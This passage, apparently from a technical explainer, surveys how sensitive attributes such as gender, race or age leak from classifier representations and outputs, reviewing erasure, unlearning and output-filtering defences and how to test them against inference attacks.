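(reconstruction error) + λ × HSIC(z′, s)

The decoder receives s separately, as in the information penalty that Song and Shmatikov tested, so z′ can omit it. The method does not use y.

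Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z′ is independent of s, no adversary can learn anything about s from z′. z′ then also keeps as much information about z as any representation independent of s could. Such a representation can contain only the information in z that remains once s is known, and perfect reconstruction means that z′ contains all of it.

The proof assumes that s is independent of everything else z describes. Biographies violate this assumption because some professions have many more men than women. The researchers therefore ran a simulation with three hidden traits and strengthened the link between one of them and s. Attacks on s stayed near chance throughout. The two unrelated traits remained easy to recover from z′, but the third became harder to recover as the link grew stronger. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will achieve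 either condition.

The table compares the three methods on BERT's representations of biographies. Simai and colleagues ran the tests of Obliviator and the autoencoder, while the figures for density matching come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who used different attacks:

| Method | Attack's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99% | 80% |
| Density matching, 150 directions | 56% | 66% |
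| Density matching, 50 directions | 54% | 54% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Autoencoder | 56% | 74% |

The autoencoder lost about six points of accuracy on profession, far fewer than the other methods at a similar level of leakage. Simai and colleagues chose the best of five training runs for each method they tested, so a typical run would probably do worse. The autoencoder's advantage also held for three other language models. With DeepSeek, accuracy on profession fell from 84.8% to 76.3%, while attacks on gender succeeded about 57% of the time. With Llama, accuracy fell only from about 83% to 81%, but attacks still succeeded about 63% of the time, nine points better than guessing.

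Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether z′ was independent of race in the DIAL data. They divided new tweets into samples and ran a statistical test on 20 samples of each size. With mentions as the target, the test detected no dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets, but it detected dependence in 4 of the 20 samples of 2,000 and 13 of the 20 samples of 5,000. So z′ still contained some information about race, although detecting a slight dependence across thousands of tweets is much easier than identifying one person's race.

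### What predicted professions still reveal

The predicted professions also show how much information about gender remains. Without erasure, the absolute differences between men's and women's rates across the 28 predicted professions add up to 0.57. Density matching with 50 directions reduces this to 0.29. Total variation distance is half of each sum, so the best possible attack that guesses gender from the predicted profession has a balanced accuracy of 57%, down from 64%.

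But Saillenfest and Lemberger's attacks on the representation itself were right only 54.1% of the time. The two accuracy measures differ, but they should give similar results because the groups are similar in size. A label can't reveal more than the representation it comes from, so the attacks probably missed some of the information about the attribute that remained.

Akbari and colleagues' results raise a similar doubt. With BERT, erasure reduced the average difference per profession from 0.0204 to 0.0147. An attack that guesses gender from the predicted profession would then have a balanced accuracy of about 60%. If the researchers measured this at the end of erasure, gender was still present in representations that seemed to hide it. Erasure worked much better when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The gap between the two groups' predicted labels fell from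 0.219 to 0.006, which limits the best attack using the label to a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

### Attribute unlearning

Machine unlearning usually means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model. *Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to attributes, such as whether people in a face-recognition system wear glasses. Under the paper's definition, unlearning succeeds when the model's representations have the same distribution as those of a model that learned from the same features without the unwanted attribute.

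This ideal is hard to test. To check whether a record's influence has been removed from a model, a developer can delete the record from the training data, retrain from scratch and compare the two models. The developer can't do the same for an attribute such as age, because age is not a separate part of a photograph that can be deleted. Features also interact during training, so removing one can damage others that the model needs for its task.

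Guo and colleagues' method, representation detachment, splits a network into an extractor that computes a representation z and a classifier that predicts the label y from it. A small auxiliary network estimates how much information z contains about the sensitive attribute s, the input x and the label y. The extractor learns to reduce the information about s while keeping the information about x and y. The classifier learns separately, from its own prediction errors, so the two parts can train in parallel, which saves time.

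The researchers tested the method with ResNet image classifiers on three datasets, including CelebA, and report that it removed attributes while keeping the models accurate. Despite its name, the method works during training, as adversarial censoring does, so a developer has to retrain a finished classifier to apply it.

Recommender systems offer more scope for changes after training. In a common design, the system learns a list of numbers for each user and each item, then predicts a user's rating of an item by multiplying the matching entries in their two lists and adding the results. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains that users' lists can reveal their gender, age or race even if the training data contains only ratings. Retraining from scratch does not help, because the system learns the same patterns again. The survey therefore defines attribute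 unlearning as a defence against attribute inference attacks, and researchers judge it by whether those attacks still succeed.

The system stores each user's list, so the developer can overwrite it with an edited version. Someone who later copies the system will find only the edited lists. But if training continues on the same ratings, the system may learn the attribute again. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with deleted records, which a recommender can relearn from related ratings of other users and items.

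### When the recipient can undo the edit

An edit to an ordinary classifier is easier to bypass. Akbari and colleagues note that methods applied after training leave the original network's weights unchanged. Anyone who receives the whole model can run it up to the point of the edit and read the original z. The edit protects s only from people who receive z′ or something computed from it. For example, it could limit what a cloud service learns if the user's device computes z′ and sends only that.

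A developer can make a linear edit harder to remove by merging it with the layer before it. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix M to get z, and no nonlinear step comes between the layer and the edit, the developer can replace M with PM, where P is the projection. The network then never computes the original z, but earlier layers may still reveal s. Belrose and colleagues propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE to each layer in turn. This protects each layer only against linear predictors.

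If the edit is invertible, someone who receives only the edited representation z′ may also be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested this on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with prompt toxicity as the attribute to hide. Attacks on the original representations detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy. The MiMiC edit, which matches the averages and covariances of the two groups, reduced this to 71.3%, but accuracy rose to 84.9% when the attackers reversed the edit. An edit based on the autoencoder reduced accuracy only to 77.1%, but it has no inverse because it compresses the representation.

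A projection has no inverse either. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE moves group A applicants at (−2, −1) and group B applicants at (0, −1) to the same point, so nobody can tell from that point where an applicant started.

A recipient who can change the weights can also train the network further on records with known s, teaching it to represent s again, because the input x still contains clues to s. Song and Shmatikov did something similar when they further trained an earlier layer of a censored model to identify people. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. tested adversaries who train new classifiers on fixed representations, so their results don't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore s. No edit to the classifier can prevent an adversary with enough labelled records from imputing s from x.

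## Changing only the outputs

Many services show users only the classifier's outputs, not the network or its representations. Their developers can leave the classifier as it is and filter its outputs by withholding the scores, rounding them, adding noise or passing them through a second network. Such a filter can't make the output reveal more about the sensitive attribute s. How much it reduces what the output reveals depends on where in the original output the information about s is.

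### Releasing only the label

Withholding scores hides the classifier's confidence. For the second lender, whose scores revealed group only through confidence, this lowers the best attack's accuracy from 80% to 50%. An attacker would still infer group correctly 70% of the time from the original lender's correct labels, because changing the output format does not remove the correlation between repayment and group.

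If the target attribute is itself sensitive, such as disease risk, any useful label reveals it. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* suggests other controls for these cases, such as restricting who can see the outputs and separating them from people's identities.

Someone who can query the classifier freely can also recover much of the hidden confidence. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) describes a way to do this by adding random noise to each feature of a record, submitting many of these altered copies and averaging the labels. If 95 of 100 copies of a loan application come back as "repay", the application is probably far from the threshold, and if only 55 do, it is probably close. The paper uses this method to infer facts about the training population, but a mortgage broker could apply it to a client's file.

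In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) also altered inputs and watched the labels, in their case to find out whose records were in the training data. Their attack worked as well as attacks that use scores, and they concluded that hiding or distorting scores is not enough to prevent such leaks. However, a bystander who sees one label on a screen, without the record it was computed from, can't use this method.

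### Rounding the scores

Rounding keeps some of the confidence information and can remove a signal hidden in the rest. Suppose a classifier gives each half of a group one of two scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0.28 or 0.72 | 0.32 or 0.68 |
| Scores rounded to one decimal place | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.3 or 0.7 |
| Label | Default or repay | Default or repay |

The exact score reveals every applicant's group. Rounding removes all information about the group without changing any label. But if group B's scores were 0.36 and 0.64, they would round to 0.4 and 0.6, and the attack would still be right every time.

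The second lender's scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 already have one decimal place, so it would need wider bands. It could release 0.25 in place of the lower two scores and 0.75 in place of the upper two. This would hide the group completely, but also real differences in risk. If the original scores were accurate, 84% of the group A applicants who receive 0.75 will repay, compared with 66% of those in group B.

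Rounding scores works best against attacks that need exact numbers. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) studies organizations that hold different facts about the same people and run a classifier together. One organization sees the model and its scores and tries to reconstruct the others' data. If the model is a logistic regression, it can convert each score to a logit and solve for the unknown features. A score of 0.9437 gives a logit of 2.82, but rounding it down to 0.9 gives 2.20. In the experiments, rounding to one decimal place made this attack less accurate than random guessing, while rounding to three places made little difference.

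A second attack in the same paper used a neural network that learned the correlations between the known and unknown features. Rounding the scores barely affected this attack, because the rounded scores still reflected those correlations.

### Adding noise

A service can add a random amount to each score before releasing it. If it draws new noise for every query, an adversary can submit the same record repeatedly and average the answers. The average of n answers has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The table shows how well an adversary could tell a score of 0.72 from one of 0.68 when σ is 0.1 and the noise follows a bell curve:

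| Queries about the same record | Typical error of the average | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 98% |

Randomly flipping labels has the same weakness, and so does answering with a randomly chosen member of an ensemble. If a service that flips labels returns "repay" for 80 of 100 identical queries, the classifier's real answer was almost certainly "repay".

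*PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each class's score by a random factor, with larger factors for higher-ranked classes, so the ranking and the predicted class never change. In one two-class version, the factor for the top class lies between 1.5 and 2. A top score of 0.70 then becomes a number between 1.05 and 1.40, and any single released score could have come from many original scores.

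But the released number never falls below 1.05. An adversary can take the smallest of many answers and divide it by 1.5. After 99 queries, this estimate is only 0.002 too high on average. Madabushi and colleagues prove that their method can't withstand unlimited repeated queries, and propose limiting the number of queries. The method also leaves the ranking visible, which can reveal something about s when there are many classes.

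In their experiments on images of handwritten digits divided among five organizations, rounding the outputs to one decimal place raised one attack's reconstruction error only from 0.1097 to 0.1102. Strong noise based on differential privacy raised it from 0.10 to 0.97 but cut the classifier's accuracy on the digits by about 64%.

### Fixing the noise for each record

A service can prevent simple averaging by always giving the same answer to the same record. *MemGuard* (2019), a defence against membership inference, either changes the scores in a carefully chosen way or leaves them alone, and it makes this choice only once for each record. If it chose again for every query, an adversary would eventually see both versions and could use the public formula for the probability of a change to work out which was real.

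MemGuard instead rounds each feature of the record, computes a hash (a number that serves as a fingerprint) from the result, and uses the hash to seed the random choice, so identical records always get the same answer. Because of the rounding, an adversary can't get a new random choice by changing a feature very slightly.

An adversary can still reduce the noise by averaging the scores of records that differ a little more. Suppose a lender rounds income to the nearest $1,000 before choosing the noise. An adversary can submit the same application 20 times, with incomes spaced $1,000 apart. The true scores may barely differ, but the lender adds different noise to each.

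Rounding more coarsely makes this harder but creates another problem when the noise is simply added to the score. Two records that round to the same values get the same noise, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the noise and reveals the exact difference between the original scores. The service must also keep part of the seed secret, because otherwise anyone who has the record can calculate the noise and remove it. MemGuard avoids this problem because its adversary can calculate the random number but not the probability that the service compares it with.

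Fixed noise therefore mainly protects against an adversary who repeats a query. Fresh noise protects equally well against someone who sees only one output per person. With either kind of noise, an adversary who has thousands of noisy outputs and known values of s can still learn how scores differ between groups, although the noise in the target's own score limits how well they can apply that knowledge.

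### Learning to purify the scores

A purifier is a second network that rewrites the classifier's scores. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes a version trained on real scores to make the outputs for people in the same class more alike. This is meant to keep the scores' information about the class and discard individual variation.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Purifier*, designed their method mainly against membership inference. Classifiers are often more confident about people in their training data, so the researchers wanted everyone's scores to look like those of people outside it. Their purifier has two parts:

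1. **A reformer** compresses the scores, adds noise and reconstructs them, using the predicted label as a guide. The researchers train it on people who were not in the classifier's training data. Its objective rewards accurate reconstruction and keeping the predicted label.
2. **A label swapper** gives some training records their second most likely label, so that the classifier is no longer more accurate on its training data than on new people. The researchers choose these records in advance, so repeating a query gives the same swapped label.

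The Purifier paper also tested attribute inference on a classifier that predicted gender from UTKFace photographs. The attack tried to identify which of five racial categories a person belonged to. Purifier lowered the attack's accuracy from 31.06% to 20.94%, which the paper describes as almost random guessing, while the classifier's accuracy on gender fell only from 83.08% to 82.78%.

However, random guessing is a weak baseline. In Song and Shmatikov's UTKFace experiments, always guessing the most common race was right 43% of the time. If the mix of races was similar here, the attack was less accurate than that even before purification, and there may have been no leak to remove. Yang and colleagues also tested an adversary who trains on purified scores, but only for membership inference.

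The reformer's objective does not penalize information about s. If the classifier is more confident about group A, that pattern will appear in the reformer's training data, and the reformer may learn to reproduce it. The reformer also preserves the label for nearly everyone outside the classifier's training data, so any correlation between the label and s remains.

Purification also slowed the system, which took about 18 times as long to answer a query as the classifier alone. The reformer needs suitable training data. *Purifier*'s appendix reports that a face-recognition model's accuracy fell from 78% without a defence to 40% with a reformer trained on pictures of animals and vehicles.

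### Making the label stable

Applying differential privacy to each input would give a much stronger guarantee than any of these filters. But as *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* points out, each output would then have to be about equally likely whatever the input. Everyone would get roughly the same prediction, so the classifier would be useless.

*Robust Privacy* sets a weaker requirement. A record x has (R, α)-robust privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every record within distance R of x gets the same label. Suppose a patient is 50 and the radius R corresponds to five years. Changing only their age to anything between 45 and 55 then leaves the label unchanged, so an adversary can't use the label to choose between those ages.

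The researchers achieve this with randomized smoothing, a technique developed to protect classifiers from inputs designed to fool them:

1. Make N copies of the record and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each feature.
2. Classify every copy and release the most common label.
3. Use the votes to calculate p_A, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B, an upper bound for any other label.
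4. Calculate the radius:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the radius is 0.64. A more decisive vote gives a larger radius. When the vote is too close to certify any radius, the classifier can return no prediction.

The guarantee limits how well an adversary who sees a label can tell which of two records within the radius produced it. With probability at least 1 − α, both records get the same label and the adversary can only guess. The adversary is therefore right with probability at most 1/2 + α/2, which is 50.5% for the α of 0.01 used in the experiments.

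For a particular sensitive attribute, the researchers define the set of values that are consistent with the released label y:

{a : f(a, x₋₁) = y}

Here a is a possible value of the sensitive attribute, x₋₁ is everything else in the record and f is the classifier. If the record has a certified radius R, this set includes every possible value within R of the true one, so the adversary can't use the label to rule any of them out.

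### How much the range widened

The researchers tested this on 100,000 medical insurance records, with age as the sensitive attribute. A classifier predicted whether each person was at high risk, and without smoothing it was 100% accurate. The adversary knows everything about a person except their age, has seen the label "high risk", and can query the classifier. The attack has three steps:

1. Submit the person's record with an age of 60. If the label is not "high risk", discard the case.
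2. Submit it with an age of 0. If the label is still "high risk", every age from 0 to 60 is possible.
3. Otherwise, search between 0 and 60 for the age at which the label changes, to within 0.01 years.

The length of the range from that age to 60 measures how uncertain the adversary remains. These are the results with 5,000 noisy copies per query:

| Noise (σ) | Median range of possible ages | Accuracy on risk |
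|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 23.5 years | 100% |
| 0.1 | 23.4 years | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

The highest setting widened the adversary's typical range by about six and a half years, from 36.5–60 to 30–60, and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 16 points.

Using more copies improved both privacy and accuracy. At σ = 1.0, raising N from 1,000 to 5,000 widened the range from 28.4 to 30.0 years and raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.2%. More copies also allow a larger radius to be proved, even if the labels don't change. If every copy gets the same label, the certified radius is about 2.6σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.1σ with 5,000. At σ = 0.1, this difference accounts for the whole increase in the median certified radius, from 4.15 to 4.97.

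The wider range is weaker evidence of privacy than it appears, because the experiment measured only people labelled "high risk". If the label changes at a single age for someone with a given medical history, lowering that age from 36.5 to 30 makes more ages consistent with "high risk" but fewer consistent with "low risk". The results therefore don't show whether smoothing protected people labelled "low risk".

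The length of the range also doesn't reflect how likely each age is. The researchers didn't measure how often the attack would lead to a correct guess, or compare it with imputing age from facts such as blood pressure and hospital history. Since the search stops at 60, the range can exclude the person's real age.

### What robust privacy covers

The guarantee assumes that the adversary may know every other attribute exactly but sees only the model's labels, not its scores, gradients or parameters. Repeating a query does little to weaken the guarantee, because averaging away the noise reveals the smoothed classifier's label rather than the original classifier's.

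The method suits attributes that are numerical inputs, such as age. A yes-or-no attribute is harder to hide. If the population is evenly split and the developer rescales the attribute to have a standard deviation of 1, its two values are two units apart. Even if the classifier gives the same output for all 5,000 noisy copies of an input, certifying a radius of 2 requires a σ of at least 0.64, and the smoothing adds that much noise to every other feature too. The guarantee is even less useful for an attribute that isn't a separate input, such as race in a photograph, because two people of different races may differ in thousands of pixels.

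Smoothing also isn't meant to make the label equally common in each group. If older people are more often at high risk, someone labeled "high risk" is still more likely to be old.

*Robust Privacy* reports much larger gains against a form of model inversion that needs only labels. Smoothing lowered the success rate of an attack on a face-recognition model from 73% to 21%, while the model remained 98.4% accurate. Randomly changing some of the labels lowered the attack's success rate only to 71% and left the model 95.4% accurate.

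Smoothing a model's outputs did not prevent an adversary from training a copy of the model on them. The copies became less accurate mainly when the protected model did. An adversary with a good copy can read the copy's scores and representations, even if the service releases only labels.

### When the operator is the adversary

All these filters work only if someone trustworthy applies them. If an insurer runs both the classifier and the filter, it can read the original score before rounding it. A user who distrusts the insurer has to apply the filter on their own device, or send the output through a third party they trust.

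A filter on the user's device can block some deliberate signals. In the simplest scheme described earlier, the operator hid s by making the classifier output 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. Rounding to the nearest whole number removes the signal and keeps the label, but rounding to one decimal place leaves the signal intact. An operator who knows which filter users apply can train the classifier to hide a signal that survives it, although a label can carry little extra information while staying accurate.

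Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that users release scores rather than logits, since scores leave less room for a hidden signal and are just as useful. They also consider adding random noise to the outputs, but argue that users can't do this for every classifier because it reduces accuracy. Noise may also protect users less than they expect. An app that analyses a 30-second video might send a separate score for each of 900 frames. If the hidden signal is the same in every frame and the noise is independent, averaging the scores reduces the noise by a factor of 30.

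Secure hardware can also keep the filter out of the operator's control. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* proposes that such hardware compute each prediction, simulate known attacks on it, and release it only if the leakage stays below an agreed limit. The researchers warn that this could make predictions very slow. Refusals can also reveal information about s if the hardware withholds predictions more often for one group.

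## How a filter is tested

Because a simulated adversary's failure during training can be misleading, a sound test starts afresh once training is over:

1. Freeze the classifier and its filter. Any later retraining can bring s back, so it calls for a new test.
2. Give a new adversary everything the service will release, in its final form. Add the facts the adversary would already know about each person, and auxiliary data with known s.
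3. Train several kinds of attack, from linear models to neural networks. Choose the best one on one set of people and measure its success on another.
4. Train the same kinds of attack without the classifier's outputs. The difference in success is the leakage.
5. Repeat this at several filter strengths, and report each result beside the accuracy on the target attribute y.

Step 2 covers every output because a filter may protect one and leave another exposed. In their survey, Oksuz and colleagues describe a test of MemGuard, which disguises a classifier's scores to hide who was in the training data. Adversaries who also received explanations could still tell who was in it, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89. Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing each kind of output alone and then all of them together.

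Only the outputs should change in step 4. One membership attack in the same survey used explanations and did much better than earlier attacks, but a version without explanations also did much better than they did. Much of the gain came from a new way of querying the model.

*DeSIA* (2025), a study of attacks on published statistics, sets its baseline differently, by replacing each person's s with a random value. Nobody can impute a random value from other attributes, so an attack that beats guessing must be using information from the release. This works for statistics computed from those people's records but not for a filter, because randomizing s also destroys the correlations the filter is supposed to block.

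Akbari and colleagues carry out step 5 for their erasure method. After each round of erasure, they attack the representation with several nonlinear classifiers and plot the highest attack accuracy against accuracy on y. They criticize the usual practice of reporting only the final result. If one filter limits attacks to 52% accuracy and predicts y with 70% accuracy, while another limits them to 57% and predicts y with 75%, it is unclear which is better without knowing how accurately the first would predict y if attacks reached 57%.

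### Measures that disagree

Balanced accuracy counts right and wrong guesses. AUC measures how well an attack ranks people from one group above people from the other. Log loss also accounts for confidence. It is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the attack assigned to the person's true group. With two equal groups, an adversary who ignores the outputs has a log loss of 1 bit. If the best linear model can use the outputs to lower this to 0.9 bits, the outputs carry 0.1 bits of V-information about s for linear models.

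These measures can give very different impressions of the same leak. The table compares three cases, each with two groups of equal size:

| Case | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack always gives the true group a 51% chance | 100% | 1.00 | 0.03 bits |
| The second lender's scores, which reveal group through confidence | 80% | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| One output appears only for 2% of group A, and the others reveal almost nothing | 51% | 0.51 | 0.01 bits |

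Ravfogel and colleagues use the first case to argue for defining guardedness by accuracy. The attack never makes a mistake, but its log loss is 0.97 bits, barely better than ignoring the outputs, because its probabilities are underconfident. If the family also contains a more confident version of the same attack, the best log loss in the family is close to zero and the two measures agree. But a tester who penalizes large weights too heavily, or stops training early, may measure only the underconfident version. Reporting accuracy as well as log loss guards against this.

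In the second case, an AUC calculated directly from the classifier's scores is misleading. Group A has the extreme scores and group B the middle ones, so neither group tends to score higher and the AUC is exactly 0.5. The 0.80 in the table is the AUC of an attack trained to convert each score into a probability of belonging to group B.

In the third case every average looks harmless, but if each group has 5,000 people, the output exposes 100 of them with certainty. A better measure here is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of group A that an attack can identify while misidentifying only, say, 1% of group B. Researchers who study membership inference now commonly report this measure, and *DeSIA* adopts it for attribute inference. Estimating it takes a lot of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 people from group B allows one mistake,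 so a single unusual person can change the result.

### A new adversary succeeds where the old one failed

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that the training adversary is a poor test of whether a filter works. Elazar and Goldberg trained neural networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were the tweeter's race, gender and age, each with two values. Every dataset contained equal numbers from each group, so guessing would be right half the time.

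One study trained an encoder using adversarial censoring with a gradient reversal layer. After training, it froze the encoder and trained a new attack on the encoder's representations. The new attack had the same design as the training adversary and learned from the same tweets. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the training adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time, and the new attack did so 56.0% of the time.

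| Target and sensitive attribute | Attack without censoring | New attack after censoring | Accuracy on y, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment; race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions; race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions; gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions; age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

For gender and age, censoring lowered the attack's accuracy by only about two percentage points. The training adversary's accuracy had stayed around 50% in every case, which wrongly suggested that no information about the sensitive attributes remained.

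Elazar and Goldberg checked one possible explanation, that the encoder had hidden s only in the tweets it trained on, by training attacks on 90% of those tweets and testing them on the other 10%. The attacks were still right between 58% and 64% of the time, so the encoder had not fully hidden s in its training tweets either. On 166,000 tweets not used in the censoring, the attack on race was right 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than before.

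Strengthening the training adversary helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attack's success rate on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two increased it, and with ten the network could not learn sentiment at all. Making a single adversary larger did not help remove race information from the sentiment classifier.

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues questioned part of these results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the gender and age experiments, then applied the trained attacks to other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. The accuracy of most attacks fell to about 50%, even against networks with no censoring. For example, the attack on gender in an uncensored network was right 56.8% of the time on the original collection, but only 50.9% on tweets by 100 new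 authors. The researchers concluded that the attacks had learned quirks of the original sample.

That is reassuring for people whose adversary has data only from some other population. It is less informative about an adversary who can collect records like the target's, because Barrett and colleagues did not train new attacks on the new collections. They also did not repeat the experiments on race. A tester can cover both situations by running each attack twice, once with auxiliary data from the target's population and once with data from another population.

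A weak attack can also make a filter look better than it is. Song and Shmatikov inferred sensitive attributes from censored representations much more accurately than an earlier study had. They pointed out that the earlier study tested its filter with logistic regression, a weaker model than the adversary the filter had already learned to defeat in training. Their own attack used the same design as that adversary. Its accuracy is still only a lower bound on the leakage, since their de-censoring attack recovered more.

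### How many people a test needs

A test on a small number of people can miss a leak or invent one. If an attack's true accuracy is p and the test covers n people, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Aalmoes and colleagues tested each attack on 247 people in the COMPAS data and 1,238 in the census data. For an attack measured at 50% accuracy, the margin of error is 6.2 percentage points on COMPAS and 2.8 on the census data. An attack that scores 50% on the 247 people in COMPAS could therefore be right 56% of the time in general. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,600 people.

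Balanced accuracy has a wider margin when one group is small, because that group counts for half of the result. With n₀ and n₁ people in the two groups, the margin for an attack near 50% is:

1.96 × ½ × √(0.25/n₀ + 0.25/n₁)

The table applies this to a single run of each test, using the group sizes implied by the paper:

| Data and sensitive attribute | People tested | People in the smaller group | Margin |
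|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: race | 247 | 121 | 6 points |
| COMPAS: sex | 247 | 47 | 8 points |
| Census: race | 1,238 | 124 | 5 points |
| Face photographs: race | 329 | 13 | 14 points |

Aalmoes and colleagues averaged ten runs, which narrows these margins. Their results for race in the photographs still varied by about 10 points from run to run.

The formulas assume that the records are independent, but tweets by the same author are not. In the study by Barrett and colleagues, the 100 new authors wrote 49,600 tweets. The margin would be 0.4 points if every tweet counted separately, and 10 points if each author's tweets counted as one record. The attack on gender in the censored network scored 52.6% on these tweets, which differs from chance by far more than the first margin and far less than the second. The researchers did not count this score as significantly better than chance.

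Trying many attacks creates the opposite error, which is to overstate how much the outputs reveal. If a tester runs ten worthless and unrelated attacks on 247 people and reports the most successful, it will appear to be right about 55% of the time on average, rather than 50%. Step 3 avoids this by choosing the attack on one set of people and measuring it on another.

### What the headline figure leaves out

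An attack that is weak on average can still be reliable for some people. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment on sentiment and race ten times, with different random starting points, and used the ten resulting attacks to label the same 10,000 or so tweets by race. At least nine attacks gave the same label to 946 tweets, and that label was correct for 776 (82%). A single attack predicted race correctly only 56% of the time. A real adversary would have one censored network rather than ten, but could look for the same kind of tweet by keeping only the attack's most confident guesses.

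*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) documents the same weakness in tests of membership inference. The paper measures attacks only on "canaries", which are records added to the training data and designed to resemble the most vulnerable ones, and it adapts each attack to the defence. None of the five defences it examines gave effective protection under these conditions. A tester concerned with s could similarly report separate results for people whose s is unusual given their other attributes, since work by Kabir and colleagues suggests that exposure varies greatly between records.

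A test also covers only the attributes that someone thought to record. Many datasets record no suitable attribute, so *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* constructed yes-or-no sensitive attributes for several of its benchmarks, either from the input variables or from the task labels. An attribute constructed from the task labels is a poor test of a filter, because any accurate prediction reveals it. One constructed from an input may be much easier or harder to hide than ethnicity. Where a dataset records several real attributes, a tester can leave one out of the filter's training and then test whether an attack can recover it. The result gives some idea of how the filter treats attributes that nobody listed.

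As with proxies, testing attributes one at a time can miss a leak in their combination. Suppose a group has equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men, and a classifier gives the positive label to all the young women and all the older men, and to nobody else. Half of each sex and half of each age group get the label, so separate tests for sex and age find no leak. An adversary who knows someone's age can still infer their sex from the label. Step 2 catches this if the tester gives the adversary people's ages, but testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so a test with 10,000 people has only about ten people for each.

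Finally, the population may change after the test. The original lender's group-aware filter hides group completely by flipping two-sevenths of the "default" labels in group A and two-sevenths of the "repay" labels in group B. If group A's repayment rate then rises from 30% to 50% while group B's stays at 70%, the same filter gives "repay" to 64% of group A and 50% of group B, and an attack on the label can be right 57% of the time. The filter now leaks because it still corrects for the original difference between the groups, which has halved. The lender would need to repeat the test on recent applicants to detect the leak.

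### Failed attacks and proofs

A successful attack proves that a leak exists, apart from sampling error, but a failed attack shows only that one adversary, using one method on one set of records, did not find one. An attack's success rate is a lower bound on what the best adversary could achieve, and a proof can give an upper bound. If the strongest attack a tester can devise is right 56% of the time and a theorem limits every attack to 60%, the best possible attack is right between 56% and 60% of the time.

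For a yes-or-no label, Aalmoes and colleagues proved that an adversary who sees only the label can be right at most (1 + d)/2 of the time, where d is the demographic parity gap. This limit covers every such attack, including ones not yet invented, which a tester could not establish by training attacks that fail. The tester needs to estimate only d. Suppose the classifier labels 500 of 1,000 people in group A "repay" and 520 of 1,000 in group B. The measured gap is 0.02, with a 95% margin of 0.044, so d could plausibly be as high as 0.064. The best attack on the label would then be right at most 53% of the time.

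This ceiling holds only if the people in the test represent those who will use the service and the adversary sees one label per person and nothing else. If the adversary also knows the applicant's district, the tester has to compare the groups within each district. With 20 districts of equal size, each has only 50 people from each group, so the margin on its gap grows to 0.20. Even if the measured gap in a district were zero, the data could not rule out an attack that is right 60% of the time there.

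The same counting works for scores if the service rounds them to a few values. The tester can then estimate the total variation distance between the groups. Sampling error tends to make this estimate too high, which is safer than too low. Counting fails for a representation of 768 numbers, because nearly every person has a unique list and there are almost no repeats to count. Coarser outputs are therefore easier to test, regardless of how much they reveal.

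For representations, developers have to rely on theorems with more demanding conditions. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues prove a guarantee for two-class labels that assumes protection against discretized linear models, but RLACE, the method they tested, guards against ordinary linear models. The guarantee also applies to the whole population, whereas a developer can check guardedness only on a sample. The researchers leave precise guarantees for samples to future work. Unless a developer shows that each condition holds for the model in question, such a theorem offers no more assurance than a failed attack.

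### Shared tests

Recent studies of concept erasure mostly use the same two datasets, Bias in Bios and DIAL, but they use different attacks, so their leakage figures are not strictly comparable. DIAL's race labels are predicted from the words in a tweet and its author's location, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only those with a confidence above 80%. They describe the result as an extreme case in which language is very predictive of race. An attack on DIAL measures how well an adversary can recover a dialect label, which may be easier than inferring a person's race.

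Oksuz and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2026, call for a benchmark to make results comparable. It would keep the task and what the adversary already knows the same, and vary only what the service returns: labels alone, scores, lists of important features, or counterfactuals, which are similar inputs that would have received a different prediction. They also ask researchers to report how many queries the attack makes, how results differ between records, and which other outputs remain unprotected.
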